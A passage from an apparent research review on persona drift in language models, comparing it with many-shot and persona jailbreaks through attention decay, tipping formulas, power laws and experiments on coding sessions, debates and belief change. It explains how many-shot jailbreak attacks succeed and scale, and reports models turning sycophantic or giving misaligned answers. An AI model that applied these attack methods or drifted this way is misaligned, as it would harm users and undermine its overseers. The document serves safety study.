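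Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute the idea that drift keeps growing. They measured how far three models' next-word probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, given the same conversation and goal. The gap fluctuated around a stable level, and reminders lowered the estimated level for Llama 3.1 8B from 20.4 to 17.6. Attention decay could still fit these results, because it slows as a conversation grows. If attention is spread evenly and rounds are equal in length, the second round roughly halves a short prompt's share of attention, but the tenth lowers it by only about a tenth. In conversations this short, change that is slowing in this way is hard to distinguish from change that has stopped.

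### Competition for attention

Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, ask when a model that starts well will begin to produce undesirable output. In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), they derived an exact formula for a single, very simple attention head and checked it against a simulation of that head. They extended the formula to whole phrases and tested it on real models in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026).

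The formula uses the dot product to measure how well two vectors match, which is the same multiply-and-add calculation used in a projection. Suppose the user's request is R = (1, −0.7), a good reply is G = (1, 0) and a bad reply is B = (1.2, 1). The attention head mixes the vectors in the conversation into one context vector, and the next reply is whichever of G and B has the larger dot product with that vector.

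At first the context contains only the request. R·G is 1 and R·B is 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, so the model gives a good reply. That reply joins the context, where its score is G·G = 1 with another good reply and G·B = 1.2 with a bad one. Each good reply therefore reduces the lead of good replies over bad ones by 0.2.

The weight on each vector depends on the exponential of its dot product with the latest vector. In this example R·G and G·G are equal, so every vector has the same weight after the first reply, and we can find the winner by adding up the scores.

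| Good replies so far | Total score for a good reply | Total score for a bad reply | Next reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | good |
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 | good |
| 2 | 3 | 2.9 | good |
| 3 | 4 | 4.1 | bad |

In general, if the weights are allowed to differ, the number of good replies before the tip is

n∗ = [e^(R·G) × (R·G − R·B)] / [e^(G·G) × (G·B − G·G)]

rounded up to a whole number. (The formula for real models also divides the exponents by a constant.) The numerator is the request's pull towards a good reply, and the denominator is the push that each good reply gives towards a bad one. Here the exponentials cancel, and n∗ = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which rounds up to 3. If the numerator is negative, the first reply is already bad. If the numerator is positive and the denominator negative, good replies reinforce themselves and the model never tips.

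The tip can also be described as a loss of attention, which occurs when the request's share of the mixture falls below 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. The share is a third after two good replies and a quarter after three. *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) derives the same threshold for a simplified model with any number of layers. Extra layers delay the tip because each one adds some of the request back in.

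A delayed tip needs G·B to be larger than G·G. No vector of the same length as G has a larger dot product with G than G itself, so the delay depends on bad replies having longer vectors, as B does here. Johnson and Huo use raw vectors, whose lengths vary, and report that differences based on angle alone were typically ten to a hundred times smaller. Real models rescale their activations before computing attention, so it is doubtful how far this part of the mechanism applies to them.

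### How well the formula predicts

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, using three loaded prompts, such as a question about whether the Earth is flat. For each of the 18 combinations, they predicted whether undesirable content would come immediately or after a delay. The formula was right in 16 cases, compared with 13 for always predicting "immediately".

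That margin is three cases. At best, the formula corrected three of the baseline's mistakes and made no new ones, which would happen by chance one time in eight if the two were equally accurate. The cases were also not independent, since the same three prompts went to six similar models. Johnson and Huo located the tip mainly by checking when the running text's vector matched the bad examples better than the good ones, which is close to the calculation behind the prediction. As a separate check, they had Claude classify the generated sentences by meaning, and its labels agreed with the vectors in 16 of the 18 cases on whether bad content appeared. Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" has nearly the same words as the false claim, and a similar vector. The same problem could arise with chat models, because their refusals often name the thing they refuse to help with.

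Huo and Johnson later added Pythia-12B, with 12 billion parameters, and reported 19 correct out of 21, though they acknowledge that the two classes were unbalanced. None of the seven models had been trained to be an Assistant, so none had a default character to leave. The tests show that the formula can sort the openings of some small models' answers, but they provide almost no evidence about when a large chat model would change character.

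*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) provides some evidence from real conversations, analysing 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm. The odds of an undesirable reply were much higher when a larger share of the earlier conversation was undesirable (odds ratio 4.7), while the conversation's length made almost no difference (1.04). That counts against any account based on length alone. Johnson and Huo argue that only a theory like theirs fits the whole pattern, but the only rivals they rule out are fatigue, recency and persistence of topic. The Bayesian account would also predict that bad replies make further bad replies more likely. Some conversations may also have been worse throughout, in which case the earlier content would predict the later content without causing it. The analysis used labels on the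 messages, so it did not test the vectors.

### Attack and drift under the two accounts

Attention decay should weaken a character assigned in the opening text, whether a developer or an attacker wrote it. The model should then return to its default, so a long conversation would tend to undo a jailbreak that assigns a harmful character at the start. Persona jailbreaks and unprompted drift share this mechanism only where safety depends on written instructions, which a long attack and a long friendly chat could both dilute. Attention also shifts in attacks that don't depend on conversation length. *Attention Slipping* (2025) reports that it moves away from the harmful part of the request during jailbreaks.

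Attention decay alone can't explain why a model leaves its default persona when there is no system prompt to fade, as happened in Lu and colleagues' conversations about therapy and philosophy. Even if the Assistant's early messages serve as a prompt and fade in the same way, that would not explain why coding conversations stayed stable, or why some writing conversations moved back towards the Assistant. Fading also can't fully explain Li and colleagues' experiment, in which a chatbot gradually took up the instructions given to its partner, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages. Fading explains why the old instruction lost force, but the new behaviour needs another explanation, perhaps the copying circuits known as induction heads.

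The tipping formula applies even without a system prompt, and for a given vector it gives the same result whether an attacker or a lonely user wrote the text. Suppose the context in the worked example also contains a passage with the vector (1, 0.2). The tip then comes after one good reply instead of three. If the passage's vector is (1, −0.6), the tip comes after five.

Jailbreaks and drift share a mechanism here only in the trivial sense that both act through the context. To share one in a stronger sense, they would have to move the model along the same line from good to bad. In the formula, that line depends on the example phrases the researchers choose for each topic. In Pythia-12B, the line's cosine similarity with a direction associated with refusing requests was between 0.38 and 0.65 for the three loaded topics, and 0.04 for a question about the capital of France. Johnson and Huo's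 results therefore support at most a common rule for when a model tips from good to bad, and leave open whether jailbreaks and drift move it along the same line.

The accounts make different predictions about harmless text. Under attention decay, irrelevant padding weakens the system prompt. Under the tipping formula, padding changes nothing if it matches good and bad replies equally well, which is why Johnson and Huo expect saying "please" to a model to make no difference. Good replies should make the Assistant more stable in the Bayesian account, because they are evidence for it, but in the delayed case of the tipping formula each one brings the bad reply closer. An experimenter could add padding or good replies before a persona jailbreak and before a conversation known to cause drift, and see whether the model left its character sooner or later in each.

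## Experiments with many example dialogues

Because many-shot attacks and harmless tasks both produced power laws, Anthropic's researchers proposed that the attacks rely on much the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If persona drift also relies on these mechanisms, it might follow a similar curve.

### How the attack grows

Anthropic's researchers tested requests for harmful help, yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, and innocent questions, such as one about Cantonese opera, that the invented assistant answered with insults. They shuffled the examples, so no exchange continued the one before it.

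In their summary, the attack on Claude 2.0 failed completely with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. Their detailed figures for harmful requests, which stop at 205 examples, are less clear-cut:

| Examples | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
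| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Other behaviours needed fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about 8 examples. About 128 examples were enough to make nearly every answer to the psychopathy questions fit the trait in all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B.

### The power law

Counting harmful replies reveals little while a model still refuses almost everything. The researchers therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which can rise a thousandfold before the model ever gives that answer. It followed this law:

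−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

P is the probability of the harmful answer, n is the number of examples, and E is an average over many questions. The minus sign makes the left side positive, and a smaller value means a more successful attack. C sets the height of the curve. The exponent α sets how fast the model learns, since each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α). K is a floor that remains however large n gets.

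Suppose C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0. With one example, the left side is 8, or a probability of 0.03%. It falls to 4 (1.8%) with four examples, 2 (14%) with 16, 1 (37%) with 64 and 0.5 (61%) with 256. These points lie on a straight line on logarithmic axes. A positive K would make the line curve and level off. If K were 0.7, the probability would never exceed about 50%.

Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so they picked up the harmful behaviour from fewer examples. This may not hold for every task. In an older family of models, Anthropic could fit the results on two harmless tasks (a test of common misconceptions and a set of school mathematics problems) with one exponent for all sizes, and only the floor changed with size. The same formula did not fit the results on the psychopathy questions.

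### Why varied examples spread to new topics

An attacker may not have examples on the topic of interest, so the researchers tested examples on topics different from that of the final question. Examples only about discrimination did not make Claude 2.0 answer questions about deception. Examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples about deception. For questions on most other topics, the mismatch weakened the attack, but success still rose with the number of examples.

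The Bayesian account offers an explanation. An assistant who answers fifty discriminatory questions might comply with every request, or might just be prejudiced. The examples fit both characters equally well, and the prejudiced one could still refuse to help with a fraud. If the fifty answers cover drugs, violence and discrimination, only the character who complies with every request fits.

A conversation with a lonely user tends to stay on a few subjects, so by this reasoning it could turn the Assistant into a devoted companion without making it more likely to help with fraud. A persona jailbreak that names a thoroughly compliant character would have broader effects, even if both failures came from the same kind of inference.

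Anthropic also varied the labels that mark who is speaking. Swapping or replacing them changed the height of the curve but hardly changed its slope. To find out why the attack still worked, the researchers computed a direction in the model's activations that separates the user's label from the assistant's, then replaced both labels with unrelated words. Over the first few exchanges, the activations for these words came to match the correct roles, even when they had started out reversed. The model was evidently inferring from the text which speaker was the Assistant, as both the Bayesian account and persona selection require.

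### Harmless tasks and induction heads

Six harmless tests, including logic puzzles, trivia and common-sense questions, served as a comparison. The probability of the right answer followed a power law in these as well. However, the harmless tests used the model that was later post-trained to make Claude 2.0, while the harmful tests used Claude 2.0 itself. The curves also match only in form, because each task has its own constants.

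Not every model gains much from many examples. On harmless tabular classification tasks, *MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that going from 8 to 512 examples improved GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 4.7% and o3-mini's by about 1.8%. o3-mini's accuracy fell between 64 and 512 examples.

To explain the power laws, Anthropic turned to induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Marta Silva" appears early in a text and "Marta" comes up again, an induction head makes "Silva" more likely. An earlier head records at each token what the previous token was. The induction head uses this record to find the token that followed "Marta" before and copy it.

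The researchers' first simplified model extends this idea to whole examples. Early layers compress each example into one vector, a single attention head averages these vectors, and later layers use the average to answer the question. The average becomes more stable as the number of examples, n, grows, and its expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. To a first approximation, the effects of errors in opposite directions cancel, and the remaining effect on the answer is proportional to the squared error. The probability of success therefore approaches its limit as a power law in n with exponent −1.

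Their second simplified model does not depend on random error. The head gives some attention to a marker at the start of the text, and each new example takes some of it away. If the marker attracts as much attention as one example, its share after n examples is 1/(n + 1), or a fifth after 4 examples and about a hundredth after 100. The exponent is again −1. The same arithmetic could let a growing transcript outweigh a system prompt, so it would apply to an ordinary conversation as well as to an attack.

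Anthropic did not test whether either process occurs in a real model. Both give an exponent of −1, so neither explains why the exponent rose with model size in the harmful tests. One process reduces noise and the other dilutes attention, yet both produce the same curve, so the shape of a curve is weak evidence of its cause.

### What training changes

If jailbreaking and ordinary learning from context use the same mechanism, it should be hard to train away one without damaging the other. Anthropic's first results were consistent with this. Both supervised training and reinforcement learning raised the curve but left its exponent almost unchanged, so the attack still works but needs more examples. In the example above, doubling C from 8 to 16 raises the number of examples needed for a 37% success rate from 64 to 256.

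The researchers then trained models specifically to answer harmlessly after attacks with up to ten examples and tested them on attacks with up to thirty. The exponent again stayed about the same.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, replicated the power law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using up to 48 examples. But fine-tuning the model on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks that ended in a proper reply, also changed the slope. For insults it went from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer helped the attack. With 48 examples, the attack almost never worked on the fine-tuned model, whereas the original was highly vulnerable.

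The two results may conflict less than they seem. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 65 examples and tested on shorter ones, while Anthropic tested on attacks three times as long as any in its targeted training. The fine-tuned Llama may have learned to recognise attacks of familiar lengths. On one set of harmful questions, its curve still sloped downwards, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would begin to work at around 256 examples, which would not fit in the context window they used.

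The fine-tuned model could still learn a harmless task from examples, labeling strings of ones and zeros as odd or even. Its training had included some number sequences to protect this ability. Even so, the result counts against the strongest version of Anthropic's hypothesis, that harmful and harmless examples work through exactly the same process. If they did, flattening the curve for one should have flattened it for the other. Both kinds of examples may still share the process that extracts a pattern and differ in whether the model then acts on it.

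Anthropic's results with a simpler defence support this reading. An attack with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time on questions about deception. Putting twenty refusals before the attack lowered the success rate only to 54%, but putting a written warning before and after it lowered the rate to 2%. The examples were all still in the context, so the warning must have changed what the model did with them.

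### Models from 2026

In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave between 0 and 12 harmful examples to seven models that accept both text and images. With text examples, the attack's success rate rose from 11% to 47% on GPT-5.4 and from 19% to 51% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. These figures overstate the effect of examples alone, because the researchers also altered the inputs, including the final question, to optimise them for getting past a model's defences.

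Twelve text examples added between 1.4 and 2.0 to the log odds for every model, from a small Qwen to GPT-5.4. The models differed more in their starting log odds than in how much the examples added. This agrees with Anthropic's finding that post-training changes the height of the curve.

Zhang and colleagues assume that each example adds the same amount to the log odds. Their equation predicted success rates that weren't used to fit it with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points, but in their data, later examples seem to add less than earlier ones. On GPT-5.4, the first four text examples added about 1.2 to the log odds, and the next eight added about 0.8 in total. This is closer to Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which each new example adds less evidence than the one before.

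That formula is less accurate when the examples conflict. In it, an example that goes against the persona cancels one that fits, so equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples should have no effect. When Zhang and colleagues used four of each, GPT-5.4's rate of harmful answers was 29%, compared with 11% with no examples and 36% with eight harmful ones. The rate rose in all seven models. With two harmful examples and six harmless ones, the rates were within about 4 points of those with no examples, so it took roughly three harmless examples to cancel a harmful one. If conversations work the same way, a few out-of-character replies could outweigh a larger number of good ones.

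They also spread the same examples over the turns of a dialogue instead of putting them in one prompt. With eight text examples, the attack on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 53% in a single prompt. So the effect does not depend on the examples arriving all at once, though an attacker still chose all of them.

Other experiments concern behaviour that the examples do not demonstrate. Afonin and colleagues found that a few examples of bad advice on one subject can make a model misbehave on unrelated ones, an in-context version of the emergent misalignment seen in models trained on insecure code. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, later gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial advice and then asked about other matters. When the advice was presented as earlier responses for the model to continue, 29% of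 its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 1% when the same advice was presented as documents to consult. The results were almost the same with reckless advice about extreme sports.

Bad text in the context therefore affects a model only if the model treats it as a pattern for its own behaviour. Even when the bad text was in documents, adding an instruction to continue in the same manner made over half of the answers misaligned. The same instruction had no such effect when the documents contained sensible advice.

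In a comparison that bears directly on drift, Liu and colleagues put the bad advice into the assistant's own earlier turns, where a model's past replies appear in a real conversation, and did not ask the model to continue in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 then gave misaligned answers at most 4.8% of the time. On this evidence, a few bad replies in the transcript are not enough to change how these models behave on other subjects. But drift is usually a change within the subject of the conversation, which could happen more easily.

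Susceptibility also varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller effect than Gemini, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. Even 128 examples did not consistently affect several smaller open-weight models, which mostly refused or became incoherent. In Gemini, the effect of the financial advice was strongest with two to eight examples, then weakened as the model refused more often. Neither a power law nor a sigmoid can describe a curve that rises and then falls. Perhaps more examples made the bad pattern clearer but also easier to recognise as something to refuse.

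Neither study repeats Anthropic's test of plain harmful requests with hundreds of examples, so neither shows whether the power law Anthropic found still holds for models of this generation.

### What averaging can hide

Averaging is one of many processes that produce power laws. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied models that get many separate attempts at each problem. If a model's chance of success on one attempt is p, its chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. But earlier researchers had found that success averaged over many problems approached 100% as a power law.

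The average failure rate follows a power law because of the hardest problems, even though the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. Suppose that p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the problems. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. A problem with p = 0.5 has a failure rate of only 0.2% after 9 attempts, so nearly all of the remaining failures come from problems with a very small p.

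Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this pattern in data on mathematics problems and repeated jailbreak attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception, and its average did not follow a power law. They explained that the test had no very hard prompts for this model, which eventually complied with every harmful prompt.

Examples in a prompt are not separate attempts, so this result does not transfer directly to many-shot jailbreaking. Schaeffer and colleagues also take the logarithm of an average probability, while Anthropic averages the logarithms. But averaging over questions could still produce a power law in Anthropic's measure. If the negative log probability for each question falls as e^(−rn) with the number of examples n, and the learning rate r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average over questions is (1 − e^(−n))/n, which is almost exactly 1/n once there are more than a few examples. Fitting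 a curve to each question separately would show whether this is happening. If it is, Anthropic's exponent reflects the mix of questions in the test as much as how the model learns.

### Two formulas for the same curve

Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a sigmoid in N^(1−α), and Anthropic's power law both describe how a persona takes over as examples accumulate, but they are not two versions of one law. (The α in each is a different quantity.) In the sigmoid without steering, the log odds are b + γN^(1−α). Once they are well above zero, the negative log probability is approximately

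e^(−b) × e^(−γN^(1−α))

which shrinks faster than any power of N. On logarithmic axes, it bends downwards more and more steeply instead of following a straight line.

The table compares the sigmoid for b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5 to a power law with no floor, chosen to match the sigmoid at 4 and 16 examples.

| Examples | Negative log probability, sigmoid | Negative log probability, power law | Probability, sigmoid | Probability, power law |
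|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.02 | 4.02 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 12% | 12% |
| 64 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 88% | 32% |
| 256 | 0.00005 | 0.60 | over 99.9% | 55% |

Tests on short prompts alone might not be enough to choose between the formulas, which make very different forecasts for long prompts. They also differ when there are no examples, where the sigmoid gives a small positive probability and the plain power law gives zero. Anthropic's researchers tried a modified power law that replaces n with (1 + n/n_c), where n_c is an extra constant. This version avoids the zero probability and fitted the psychopathy results better at small n.

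Part of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Bigelow and colleagues used questions with one-word answers, where the probability of "yes" can approach 100%. A paragraph of harmful advice can be worded in many ways, so the probability of one exact wording stays low even when the model will certainly comply. A floor such as K makes sense for such longer answers, but the sigmoid has none.

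Arora and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in fit between their Bayesian law and the power law, even with prompts that nearly filled the models' context windows. Under the Bayesian law, the remaining error shrinks exponentially, as it would in a sigmoid, which is much faster than under the power law. If we cannot tell the two laws apart with such data, a similar-looking curve for drift would be very weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

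Both formulas could also be right, with the sigmoid describing each question and the power law describing the average across questions. If the questions differ enough in how fast the model learns them, the average of the sigmoids' logarithms can follow a power law, as in the calculation above.

### From lists of examples to conversations

Harmless examples are a good control for harmful ones because both kinds of prompt have the same structure. Ordinary conversations differ from both because the replies vary, each message responds to the one before, and the model writes its own replies.

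Conversations that drift also have no obvious equivalent of n. A user might confess loneliness in one turn and ask about dinner in the next, and it would make little sense to count those turns as two units of the same evidence. A drift curve plotted by turn could therefore look irregular even if the mechanism were the same as in many-shot jailbreaking.

None of these experiments tracks drift over the turns of an ordinary conversation. Dongre and colleagues did follow models turn by turn, and they found a stable level of drift. That result fits neither a power law approaching full adoption of a new character nor a sigmoid. But they measured word choice, and a model can change its wording without changing character.

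Li and colleagues' method of testing a model at each round could supply the missing curve. A researcher could apply it to conversations in which the model drifted and to equally long conversations about code, measuring at every turn how likely the model was to give a certain out-of-character answer. A fair comparison with many-shot jailbreaking would require testing the same model on the same questions after 1, 2, 4 and more examples of the character it had drifted towards, instead of examples of psychopathy or insults.

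## Behaviour in long ordinary conversations

If an ordinary conversation works like a list of examples, each turn should change the model a little, and the change should keep growing as long as new turns add evidence. Testing this requires measuring a model's character at many points in conversations that nobody designed as attacks. Several teams have done so, but they use "drift" to mean two different things.

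### Two kinds of drift

A model can drift from a character assigned by a developer back to the default Assistant, or from the default Assistant into something else. Only drift away from the default resembles a persona jailbreak. Drift back to the default is more like a jailbreak wearing off, and the change inside the model should run in roughly the opposite direction. Evidence about one kind of drift therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

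The agent Paul clearly slid back after a software fault removed its persona. In Fraile Navarro's main experiment, the agent without its persona failed in all 10 sessions after one automated status check and in all 10 after fifteen. More checks changed only the form of the failure. After one check, the agent in half the sessions ignored the person who greeted it and returned only an acknowledgement code. After fifteen, it never did this and instead explained that the message was meant for Paul.

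This looks like a switch, although a gradual change could have finished before the first check. The experiments also found changes that weren't visible in ordinary replies. In one follow-up, the greeting left out Paul's name and all ten agents answered normally, but when asked who was speaking, all ten identified as Claude. In another, the person had talked 18 agents that failed to keep the persona back into normal conversation. When asked, only one of them still spoke as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the persona.

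### Drift in coding sessions

*ContextEcho* (May 2026) measures departures from the default persona in coding, a setting where Lu and colleagues had found models stable. It uses 57 sessions from 29 people who had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, or OpenAI's, Codex CLI, for their own work. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns.

The researchers copied a session at some point, added an unrelated question to the copy, recorded the answer and discarded the copy, so the questions never affected the session. They wrote 25 questions and based their main results on five, such as which programming language the model likes best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3, giving a 3 to answers that disclaimed personal preferences in the Assistant's usual way and a 0 to those that simply announced a favourite. For comparison, the tested model answered the same questions after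 meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the session, a gap of +0.83.

The researchers tested 23 models from 10 organisations at points along one session of 9,643 messages. The gaps ranged from −0.15 for Cohere's Command R7B, which became slightly more Assistant-like, to +1.00 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. In 17 models the gap was at least +0.30. Kimi's figure comes from a single point in the session. The other models were tested at twelve points, and their largest gap was +0.83. Knowing the developer helped little in predicting the gap, since Anthropic's models alone ranged from −0.05 to +0.83. On factual questions such as 7 times 8, the gap was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested, so the session had not simply made the answers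 worse.

The change was fairly mild. The models still mostly answered as the Assistant when asked who or what they were, but they drifted by claiming to have tastes, experiences or a relationship with the user. None of the questions tested whether a model had become more willing to cause harm.

The researchers also looked closely at the first 1,500 messages, asking four Claude models each question in five wordings. The drift gaps were:

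| Messages so far | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.68 | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.08 |
| 5 | +0.44 | +0.04 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | +0.64 | +0.68 | +0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | +0.68 | +0.72 | +1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | +0.72 | +0.76 | +0.92 | +0.12 |
| 1,500 | +0.84 | +0.60 | +0.80 | −0.12 |

Most of these figures are uncertain by about ±0.3 to 0.5, so small changes mean little. Sonnet 4.5 had drifted after one message, Sonnet 4.6 changed somewhere between the fifth and twenty-fifth messages, and Opus 4.1 never changed. Drift did not build up slowly and uniformly. Across all 57 sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 already showed a gap at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and the gap was slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. Compaction changed the gap by an average of −0.03 over 169 occasions, which is within the 0.08 margin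 that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no effect.

In most tests the model saw only a fixed-size window of the session, which could have hidden a slow accumulation because the model had no more text to learn from late in the session than early on. When the researchers repeated the test with untruncated sessions, the gap still changed by only +0.01 from start to finish, with a margin of error of about 0.18.

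This is hard to reconcile with the idea that evidence grows steadily. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula with α = 0.5, the evidence after 9,643 messages would be almost ten times the evidence after 100. The formula could still be right if coding turns also contain evidence for the Assistant, which would hold the total down. But shuffling the session, or replacing it with somebody else's, produced about the same shift, which suggests a simpler explanation. The models may recognise a working session between colleagues and adopt the manner that goes with it. That could still be an inference about who is speaking, but one that is complete after a few messages.

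A more serious limitation is that most of the models were reading a replayed conversation. Claude wrote the assistant's side of the session given to all 23 models, so a GPT or Mistral model received thousands of words in Claude's style labelled as its own. This seems closer to many-shot jailbreaking with harmless examples than to a model drifting by itself. The researchers acknowledge that they have not tested this group for drift in sessions the models wrote themselves.

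The size of the effect also depends on which model scores it. For Sonnet 5, the average gap across all sessions was +0.17 according to the main judge, but the averages from five judge models ranged from −0.12 to +0.17. The judges agreed more closely on how the models ranked by drift. In September 2026 the researchers added newer models, and Claude Opus 5 had a gap of +1.20, larger than any in the original group, while GPT-6 had almost none.

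The reminder that restored the Assistant's usual manner raised Sonnet 5's average score from 1.54 to 2.91, while similarly structured reminders about unrelated topics raised it to around 2. However, the first reminder included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which comes close to supplying the answers to the test questions.

### Conversations between models

When two models talk to each other, neither has a human user to follow, so it is easier to see how their behaviour changes on its own. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (June 2026), models debated either a copy of themselves or a different model on 20 controversial topics, for 20 turns each. The researchers used a separate program to convert each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style, so the numbers are not the debaters' activations.

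When models debated copies of themselves, the conversations started in about the same place, but each model's moved towards a separate region over the turns. For every model, the distance to the nearest other region was about 1.2 to 2 times the typical spread within its own. The regions appeared again when the researchers removed the instruction to take sides. The debates are better evidence of gradual change than the coding sessions, though the smooth paths are averages over topics and could hide sudden jumps in single debates.

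When two different models debated, they usually moved towards each other. Their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself, but some models moved more than others. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would have ended with its own copy and 1 means it ends where its partner would have, Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Haiku's partners picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. Models also moved a long way in directions that led to neither model's usual region, so their behaviour was not just a blend of the two.

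If each model drifts to its own region, drift differs in at least one way from a persona jailbreak, where the attacker chooses the character. The two could still share a mechanism if a jailbroken model, as it kept talking, ended up in the region it reaches without an attack. The debates don't test this, but they do show that the other speaker's style alters the model's, which presumably also happens when that speaker is a person.

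### Changed opinions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same questions before and after a task. In one set of tasks, a model from another company spent ten rounds debating the tested model or trying to persuade it. The questions were moral dilemmas and requests that one model would accept and the other refuse. GPT-5 changed its stated answer 54.7% of the time after a debate and 72.7% of the time after its partner tried to persuade it with facts. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 24.9% and 27.2%.

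These changes are large, but the partner was trying to cause them, and they did not necessarily make the model less safe. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the risky requests and tended to convince its partner that they were harmful. Some of GPT-5's changes therefore probably made it more cautious.

Reading is closer to ordinary use. The models read up to 80,000 words by political thinkers or about historical figures, then answered 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When the models did their own web research, which left shorter excerpts in the context, Grok 4 changed 10.8% and GPT-5 changed 1.7%. A model can change its answer by chance when asked the same question twice, but the 1.7% figure suggests that this was rare for GPT-5.

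The change was gradual on some measures but not others. In persuasion lasting two to ten rounds, the models' stated opinions shifted early and then levelled off, but their behaviour, measured by the tools they chose for a task, kept changing. The Bayesian account can fit both results if models start with lower log odds of acting on a view than of voicing it, since the same evidence would then take longer to affect their actions. Results were also mixed when models read texts. Longer conservative texts generally produced larger shifts, while progressive texts had their effect early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive.

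Geng and colleagues also blanked out the sentences most relevant to each survey question, but this did not consistently reduce the shift. After reading conservative texts, Grok 4 shifted on 90% of a small set of test cases, and it still shifted on 90% when the 200 most relevant sentences were blanked out. The model seems to have picked up a general outlook from the text and answered accordingly, much as the persona theory would predict, and was probably not weighing arguments about gun control. However, a model can change its political opinions and remain a polite, careful Assistant, so such a shift is at most a partial change of character.

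### Does a model imitate its own replies?

In an ordinary conversation, the model's own replies could serve as the examples that an attacker writes in a many-shot attack, with each slightly odd reply making the next one more likely. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how often behaviours recur in consecutive replies. They asked three small open models series of questions and recorded whether each reply contained a refusal, a factual error or sycophancy (flattering or deferring to the user).

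All three behaviours tended to repeat from one reply to the next. The model refused about 90% of the time after a refusal and about a third of the time after any other reply. When the simulated user suggested correct answers, the model deferred 55% of the time after a deferential reply and 23% of the time otherwise. With wrong suggestions, the rates were 25% and 11%.

These numbers imply limited growth in deference. If only the previous reply matters and the model's first reply is independent, the chance of deference with correct suggestions is 23%, 30% and 33% over the next three turns, and it levels off at 34%. Imitating the last reply can therefore explain an early rise followed by a plateau, as in the coding sessions. For deference to keep growing over hundreds of turns, the model would have to be influenced by much more of the conversation than its last reply.

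The runs of wrong answers may not come from the model imitating its earlier answers. Simhi and colleagues grouped similar questions together, and a model that knows nothing about cricket will get several cricket questions in a row wrong whatever it said before. The effect weakened when they shuffled the questions. They conclude that carry-over needs a coherent conversation, but gaps in the model's knowledge would produce the same result.

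Editing the history avoids this problem. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" in conversations where a user had revealed a task piece by piece, and left the user's messages unchanged. Of 595 attempts that had failed, 303 now succeeded, and of 1,329 that had succeeded, 195 now failed. The shorter history doesn't explain the improvement, because repeating the word until each reply had its original length gave almost the same average improvement (0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.069).

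They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 64% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of that is luck, since they tried about six replacements per conversation. When they repeated a sample of the most influential replacements, all three runs gave the same kind of result only 72% of the time. In a typical conversation, most replacements made no difference, and a reply's distance from the end hardly mattered. A few replies therefore matter a lot, unlike in the much smoother law of many-shot jailbreaking, where each example adds a little less than the one before.

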